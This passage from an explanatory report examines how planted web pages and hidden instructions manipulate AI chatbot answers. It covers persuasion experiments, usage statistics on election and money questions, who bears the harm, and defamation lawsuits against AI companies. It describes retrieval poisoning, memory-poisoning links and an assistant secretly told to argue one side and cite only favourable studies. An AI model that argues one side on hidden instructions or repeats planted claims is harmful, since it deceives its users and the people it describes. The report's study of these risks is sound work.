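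For these reasons, a planted answer probably has a larger effect on each person it reaches than the 0.068 SD found in the field experiment. Velez and colleagues also say that manipulation through biased sources could have larger effects than those they found.

In late July 2026, before the main experiment, the team ran a test on their platform that comes closer to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, not to volunteer any harms, and, when searching the web, to look for and cite favourable studies. For the other half, it gave both sides.

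The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the hidden effect in the main experiment. The difference fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The effect on one belief lasted longer. Participants who had talked to the one-sided version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 SD at first and still by about 0.1 SD eight weeks later. This belief concerns a fact, what experts think, so a selective choice of studies might well distort it. But the team had not registered this test in advance, and with five statements measured seven times, an effect on one of them could appear to last by chance.

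Neither experiment tested a planted falsehood. The social media instruction didn't tell the assistant to invent anything, and the researchers controlled the assistant in both experiments. An outsider's planted page would reach far fewer people, perhaps 1,000 out of 10 million, as in the earlier bank example. Even if the page changed their beliefs by 0.36 SD, the average effect across all users would be 0.000036 SD, too small for any survey to detect. The bank would still have 1,000 more worried customers, so a tiny average effect is poor evidence that a particular target is safe.

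### Forty times as many people as conversations

Estimating the total harm requires knowing how often people ask chatbots about subjects on which someone might manipulate the answers. For the midterm elections, two counts from almost the same week in September 2026 look very inconsistent.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that 0.51% of those in the United States were about elections or voting. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 21% of 2,140 American adults surveyed had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

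The main reason is that a log counts conversations and a survey counts people. The two are related like this:

share of people who asked = share of conversations × conversations per person ÷ such conversations per person who asked

During the eight weeks, 1,501 of the 202,521 conversations on Velez's platform (0.74%) were about the midterms, but the share of participants who raised the topic could have been much larger. The 3,160 participants averaged 64 conversations each. If everyone who raised the midterms did so in only one conversation, they made up 47% of participants. If each did so in five conversations, they made up 9.5%. The team did not publish the actual number of people.

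Other differences between the two September figures also matter:

- AP-NORC counted people who only planned to use AI, and some of them may never have done so.
- Its question covered every AI tool, while Anthropic counted conversations in one company's app, whose users may differ from the public.
- People misremember what they have done.

A survey's wording can also change its results considerably. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, a May poll, 15% of respondents said they were likely to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* asked in March about using chatbots to get informed about politics in general. About 56% of adults said they never did this, and the other 44% did so at least sometimes. In a national poll the same month, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI to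 research topics they were curious about.

Estimates from usage logs also depend on how politics is defined. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a public dataset from Anthropic for April and May 2026, in which "politics and public record" made up about 0.5% of US conversations. In Anthropic's September count, a broader category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. Most of that difference probably comes from the analysts' different definitions.

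### When people ask about elections

People seek more election information as a vote approaches. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. The share of conversations about politics rose by about 0.1 percentage points more in the May states, an increase of roughly 20%. The primaries are the likely cause, because related subjects such as geopolitics and personal finance showed no similar rise, though eight states is a small sample.

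The increase before the general election was much larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the shares for Election Day, which can be set beside the September count:

| Share of US conversations with Claude | Late September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |

Election conversations became about ten times as common in under six weeks. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported that election-related activity rose from less than 0.5% of use to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election. That figure covers several of the company's products and isn't for a single peak day, so it can't be used to measure how much election use has grown since.

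Someone planting false claims about a candidate therefore has by far the largest potential audience in the last days of the campaign. But that audience is spread over many contests. If every election conversation concerned a race for the House of Representatives, and interest were equal across all 435 seats, one seat would account for about 1 in 85,000 of all conversations in late September and 1 in 8,700 on Election Day. Many election conversations concern other races or how to vote, so a typical House race probably gets less attention than that, although a close one could get much more.

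Most people asked for information. Free Systems found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. AP-NORC found that 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, but its survey counted people rather than conversations and included those who only planned to use AI. A voter may also regard a factual question about a candidate as part of deciding.

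Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or make a choice in judicial races, ballot measures and other lower-profile contests. These exceptions matter more for manipulation than their number suggests, because such contests are also the most likely to be data voids.

### Questions about money

Logs also give some idea of how often people ask chatbots about money. In Free Systems' data, taxes were the subject of 0.34% of conversations with Claude in April, when Americans file their returns, and 0.14% in May. On Velez's platform, money and work came up about six times as often as the midterms, although the platform's suggested topics probably raised that figure.

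None of these counts separates questions about where to invest from questions about household budgets or job applications. They show that people regularly ask chatbots about money, but the effect of a planted investment tip depends on how many people ask about that product and then put money into it, which these counts don't measure.

### Who gets news from chatbots

The broadest survey of chatbots and news is *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), by the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford. Across its international sample, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. The survey found no increase in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Germany.

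These figures leave out many people who read AI answers without opening a chatbot. Someone who searches for a news story and reads Google's AI Overview may not think of that as using AI for news. Google switches Overviews off for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows original reporting instead. This should protect some people who search for a fresh rumour, but Overviews appeared for nearly all of NPR's questions about false stories.

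People who follow the news closely are more likely to use chatbots for it. The share who do is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among those who get news once a day. It is also higher at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. Velez and colleagues point out that politically engaged people usually have the firmest views, which makes them harder to persuade. Firm views should protect them less against a false report about something new, because even devoted news readers won't have formed a view on it yet.

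### Trust among those who use it

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The overall figure is only 20% because most respondents don't use chatbots. The figure for users is the relevant one for manipulated answers, because non-users are unlikely to see them. The survey doesn't show whether using chatbots builds trust or people who already trust them choose to use them.

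A third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one how reliable a news source is. This can help if the chatbot recognises a propaganda site. But a chatbot that has just cited such a site as ordinary local news may also say it is reliable when the user asks, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

### How many people open the sources

One figure from the same survey is easy to misread. Across 27 countries, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* places the 4% directly after the share of active users who trust AI news, which makes it look as if hardly any users check their sources. In fact, the 4% is a share of all respondents, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news at all:

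4% ÷ 9% ≈ 44%

Close to half of the people who get news from chatbots say they regularly open the sources. The true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%, because both underlying numbers are rounded.

What survey respondents do may differ from what they report. The Reuters Institute warns that people forget how often they click and tend to give answers that make them look careful. Pew recorded actual Google searches and found that users clicked an ordinary result in only 8% of visits with an AI summary. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Pew covered searches of every kind and the survey asked about news. But the gap is too wide to assume that half of all readers would catch a planted claim by opening its source.

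Chatbot users who open sources are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they do it to verify the news or find out more about the source. If doubt is what makes people check, they will be less likely to open the source of a false answer that sounds convincing.

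## Who bears the harm, and who has to pay for it

A false AI answer can hurt the person who reads it, the person or company it describes, and people who never see it. The best-documented losses come from mistakes AI tools made without being manipulated. Investigators have often found AI tools repeating planted claims, but have rarely identified a specific victim and loss.

### Readers who act on the answer

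No published case appears to trace a reader's loss to a manipulated answer. The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry on Germain's hot-dog test, *AI Chatbots Manipulated to Spread Misinformation via Simple Online Tricks*, which says the weakness "has led to real harm". But that text is AI-written and names no victim.

The closest case involves an ordinary error rather than manipulation. Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, noticed customers cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales. The government had never sued Wolf River. If the company's account is right, a false answer led these customers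 to give up a supplier they had chosen. Nobody has reported whether they then paid more elsewhere.

### The person or company described

Wolf River has more evidence of a loss than most people who complain about AI answers. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had shown. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. About 165 contracts of that size would add up to $24.7 million, and a contract's price is not its profit, so the larger figures need much more proof. The complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation against the company, which suggests that nobody planted it.

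The clearest victims of planted claims about named people that have reached AI answers are politicians such as Zelenskyy and Merz. The damage from these answers would be almost impossible to measure, because so much else affects a national leader's reputation. In business, some clients pay Chinese vendors to plant damaging information about competitors, but no company appears to have shown publicly that it lost customers this way.

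### The magazine that never ran the story

In NPR's test, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a report about Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. *Le Point* had never published such a story. Someone had made a video impersonating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread it. Meta AI's late caveat covered only the lack of confirmation from the French and Ukrainian governments and did not correct the false attribution to the magazine.

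A reader who later learns that the story was false may blame the magazine. NPR did not report that *Le Point* lost readers or money, and no other outlet appears to have documented such a loss. Propagandists can also borrow a chatbot's reputation by presenting its repetition of their story as independent confirmation. Sadeghi reports that Chinese and Russian state media have quoted chatbots' answers to support their own unproven claims.

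### Honest competitors

Most AI recommendations name only a few products. If an answer lists five and one is a planted brand, the honest company that would have come fifth is left out. Wolf River learned of its problem from customers who had already signed contracts, but a company left off a list never hears from the people who would have chosen it, so it may not know it has lost them.

Tang and colleagues found the paid network's clients in about half of the answers they compared, but no published study, including theirs, has measured the effect on any rival's sales. Small companies may have more to lose, because Podqi found risky shopping sites about twice as often for smaller brands as for well-known ones, and small companies have fewer other ways to reach customers.

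### Everyone who needs a true answer

The public also loses if people stop believing accurate answers. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that about half of US adults who get news from chatbots have seen information there they thought was wrong, and about a third find it hard to tell what is true. These figures cover every kind of error, and they include accurate answers that people mistook for false ones.

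No study appears to have tested whether learning about manipulation makes people doubt accurate answers. The experiment in which AI fact-checks made readers doubt accurate headlines suggests that it could. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group about planted pages and then showing everyone the same accurate answers. Some loss of trust would be reasonable, since people who believe everything a chatbot tells them are easier to deceive, but it becomes a harm when they reject accurate answers as readily as false ones.

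### Is the burden unequal?

The best evidence of inequality concerns language. In February 2026, the Stanford researchers put 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories to each of six chatbots. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five BBC services, which covered the United States and Canada, French-speaking Africa, and news in Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Hindi users therefore got wrong answers about twice as often.

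The chatbots read Hindi well but often failed to find the Hindi article. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12% and answered 10%. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. All the questions were sent from servers in the United States, which may have steered the chatbots towards English sources.

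This test measured ordinary errors, and its implications for manipulation are uncertain. A chatbot that falls back on English pages will miss good Hindi reporting, but it may also miss a false page planted in Hindi. The risk is greater when the chatbot stays in a language with few reliable pages. Sadeghi describes tests by the Times of London and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite the Pravda network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, but gives no rates. Most speakers of the Nordic languages live in rich, well-educated countries, so the people harmed by a shortage of reliable pages in their language are not necessarily poor.

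People who know little about a topic are probably at greater risk too, because they are more likely to get a detail wrong in their question. Stanford HAI tested such questions over four days by changing one fact in each US and Canadian item.

| Chatbot | Noticed the false detail | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
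| GPT-5 | Not reported | 19% |

On the original questions, the same four models had scored between 88% and 96%. Models that detected a mistake often still answered incorrectly, and Grok often answered correctly without detecting the mistake. But the researchers wrote the altered questions themselves, so the results do not show how often less informed people ask such questions.

Costello and colleagues found no reliable age difference in how much a chatbot changed people's beliefs about conspiracy theories. Younger people may still see more manipulated answers, because close to 15% of news consumers under 25 worldwide get news from chatbots. No study of manipulated answers appears to compare people by income or education. The Stanford test could not, because it graded chatbots' answers and did not involve ordinary users.

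### Why the harm is hard to see

A false social media post has an address, a date and usually a view count, and anyone can report it. Sadeghi points out that a chatbot's answer leaves no post to flag and no view count. A company that a chatbot describes falsely may find out only if a reader mentions it.

In the earlier bank example, 400 people saw the planted claim. If each had a 1% chance of telling the bank (an invented figure), the bank would almost certainly hear about it:

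1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If only 20 people read a false claim about a local plumber, the plumber would have an 18% chance of finding out. Yet losing a few of those readers as customers could hurt the plumber more than losing a hundred customers would hurt a bank.

AI answers also change over time. Two related publishers in Munich sued Google over AI Overviews that linked them to subscription scams. The judgment of the city's regional court, LG München I (2026), describes searches on 20 January, 26 January and 10 February 2026 that produced similar texts with different wording. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. Without copies of the earlier versions, the publishers would have had little evidence to give the court.

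Counting the people who read a false answer is harder still. In a Delaware lawsuit against Google, Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, alleges that Google's AI said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Chatbots normally have no access to other people's conversations, so the number may be made up. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to trust a system that his own complaint portrays as unreliable. Judge Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, accepted the figure for now because the court could not rule it out at such an early stage. The complaint also describes two unnamed people who approached Starbuck about the claims, and his lawyer conceded that identifying them could become a problem.

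### What the courts have decided

These cases concern defamation, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the public figure must prove this about the people responsible for the statement.

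| Case | What the AI allegedly claimed | Latest step found |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | Walters had embezzled money | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota | The state had sued the company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | Starbuck had committed crimes and other misconduct | Judge refused to dismiss it in July 2026 |
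| Two publishers v. Google, Munich | The publishers ran subscription scams | Court banned the claims in May 2026; Google plans to appeal |

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him in an answer to a journalist, Frederick Riehl. *AI One Year On* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court ruled against Walters for three independent reasons. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl sat on the board of the foundation whose lawsuit ChatGPT was summarising, had seen OpenAI's warnings and found the claim suspicious (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The other two reasons, according to Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, were that Walters could not prove fault and could not recover damages.

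The only known reader was therefore unusually well placed to reject the claim. Quinn Emanuel (2026), another law firm, calls the decision reassuring for developers but narrow. The decision offers little guidance for a company whose customers believed a false answer and left.

Wolf River may become that test. The Volokh Conspiracy considers the company's case much stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private company with evidence of lost business. So far the courts have ruled only on where to hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court but missed a 30-day deadline, so a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts.

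Starbuck's complaint lists 22 statements by Google's AI between August and October 2025. Google does not argue that they were true. Adams let the case proceed but did not find that Google had defamed Starbuck, because Delaware courts consider at this stage only whether a claimant could possibly win. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but the Georgia court decided that case after the parties had exchanged evidence. Adams would not consider Google's warnings to users because the court had no record of their wording or of who saw them.

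Starbuck also says Google knew about the problem. Google's legal department received letters dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that continuing to publish falsehoods after executives and lawyers knew of them might amount to actual malice. But the court has not seen the letters, so it does not yet know which falsehoods they identified.

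Other suits involve exaggeration rather than invention. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted the eighth and ninth US cases in June. Sergii Grybniak, a businessman whom US regulators had accused of securities fraud, filed both. AI tools from Google and X allegedly stated that a court had found fraud, when it had ruled only that Grybniak failed to register an offering.

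Section 230, a US law, usually protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), in which law professor Eugene Volokh discusses the Starbuck case, takes the position that Section 230 does not cover content an AI generates. A related ruling, Bouck, let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That decision came at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026).

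### The Munich and Berlin rulings

The Munich court went further than any of the US courts. On 28 May 2026 it issued an interim order barring Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The order awarded the publishers no damages.

The court treated the Overview as Google's own statement, rejecting Google's argument that it only displayed information from other websites. Google's system had organised the material into a new text and drawn connections that none of the cited pages contained. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the court also reasoned that if the false claim exists only in the Overview, the publishers cannot sue any of the websites it cites, so excusing Google would leave them with nobody to hold responsible.

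The judges also rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle reports that Google said it would appeal.

Four days later, a Berlin court sided with Google in a trademark dispute. A perfume maker had objected to AI answers that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the answers closely followed the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The court concluded that Google was not using the perfume maker's trademarks for its own advertising. The ruling does not contradict Munich's, which concerned defamation. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court had also rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because it found that the Overview was not false when read in full, but it accepted that Google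 could be liable for a false one.

### When somebody else planted the claim

In all these cases, the claimants blame the AI company for what its tool produced. No court appears to have decided who must pay when an outsider plants a false page and a chatbot repeats it. In the Starbuck case, Google did allege manipulation, but through prompts rather than a planted page. According to the complaint, Google's AI generated text admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that manipulative prompts had produced this text, but the judge declined to assume so before the parties had exchanged evidence.

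The German rulings suggest how a court might approach a planted page. Suppose a fake news site reports that the small regional bank has blocked withdrawals, and an AI tool finds the story. It might answer in any of these ways:

- **It attributes the claim.** The tool reports that one website claims the bank has blocked withdrawals, and links to it. This resembles the search format in the Berlin case.
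- **It adopts the claim.** The tool states as fact that the bank has blocked withdrawals and advises customers to move their money. The advice and confident wording make this look more like Google's own statement in Munich, even though the fact came from the fake site.
- **It adds to the claim.** The tool also mentions a police investigation that no page reports. The planter caused the answer, but the AI made up part of it, as in Munich.

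The second answer is the hardest to judge. The Munich court reasoned in part that the publishers had nobody else to sue. The bank could sue whoever runs the fake site, but if that person is anonymous or abroad, the bank is in practice as badly off as the publishers were. A company whose tool accurately repeats a planted lie could also end up with a better defense than one whose tool makes an accidental error.

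The publishers before LG München I had to rely on German law protecting a company's reputation, because EU law did not settle the matter. The court found that EU data protection law did not help them because it protects only people, not companies. The AI Act let them complain to a regulator but did not replace their right to sue. The Digital Services Act limits the liability of companies that store other people's content, but it still lets courts order those companies to stop a violation.

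Consumer and election rules apply more often to the planted material than to the AI answer. For example, China's requirement that advertising be identifiable applies to a paid article posing as an independent review. No authority appears to have used an election law to assign liability for a manipulated AI answer. Even a clear rule requiring campaigns to identify themselves would have been hard to enforce against the 37 fake local news sites before the US midterms, because nobody could establish who owned them.

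### The case for making each party pay

The most obvious person to hold liable is whoever plants the false claim, since they act on purpose and can prevent the harm at no cost by not publishing. Making planters pay could work well in commerce, because a promotional campaign has to name the product it promotes. Microsoft, for example, could trace the memory-poisoning links it found to real businesses. Investigators would still need proof that the business ordered the campaign, because otherwise a rival could plant praise for the business to get it fined. Liability is nearly useless against state propaganda. A German court can order a company in Russian-occupied Crimea to pay, but it has little chance of collecting.

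AI companies are easier to find than the people who manipulate their tools' answers, and they can afford to pay. They also choose which sources their tools rely on and how confidently the tools repeat those sources' claims. The Munich judges reasoned that only Google could influence the algorithms behind its Overviews, so Google should be responsible for the results. They added that people can use the internet well without AI summaries, which weakens the case for giving the summaries the same protection as ordinary search.

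The main objection to making companies liable for false answers is that they would suppress true ones to avoid lawsuits. Google told the Munich court that customers had posted real complaints about the publishers, including complaints about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service. The court still banned the false claims, but a business with a bad record could use the same legal tools against accurate warnings. PPC Land has reported that German companies already use EU complaint procedures to remove critical reviews. A chatbot's users would rarely notice a missing warning and would be unlikely to sue over it, so making companies liable only for false answers would push them towards saying too little.

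One compromise is to hold an AI company liable only once someone has told it about a falsehood, which spares it from checking every claim in advance. But the victim has to discover the answer before complaining, and complaints take time. The Munich publishers wrote to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. Eight days after the letter, a search still produced similar claims, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A bank run can happen within a day, so a bank facing a false rumour could not wait three weeks. Removing one answer may not be enough either. According to SKW Schwarz, the Munich court found a continuing risk because the AI could generate similar text again.

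The publisher of the false page may also have earned money from it. If sites that sell space for promotional articles had to share the cost, they would have more reason to check what they publish. But liability rules have to treat a website that knowingly sells space for false claims differently from Reddit, which cannot verify every comment before it appears, and from a comedy site whose obvious joke an AI repeats as news. An impersonated publisher such as *Le Point* should pay nothing, because it is a victim.

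The last option is to hold the user responsible, on the grounds that they saw a warning and could have opened the links. This argument helped OpenAI in the Walters case because the user doubted the answer. It is weaker for ordinary readers, since few open the sources, and a link to a planted page may show them the same lie in more detail. A warning also can't protect the person or company the answer describes. Wolf River never agreed to Google's terms for using its AI, and a notice telling customers to check the answer would not have brought back a contract they had already cancelled.

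For commercial manipulation, the evidence supports first pursuing whoever planted the falsehood, then the AI company if it leaves the falsehood in place after a specific complaint. This would help a company that finds the false answer, saves a copy and can show what it lost. It would do little for a competitor that doesn't know it was left off a list, or for people who speak a language in which nobody checks the answers.
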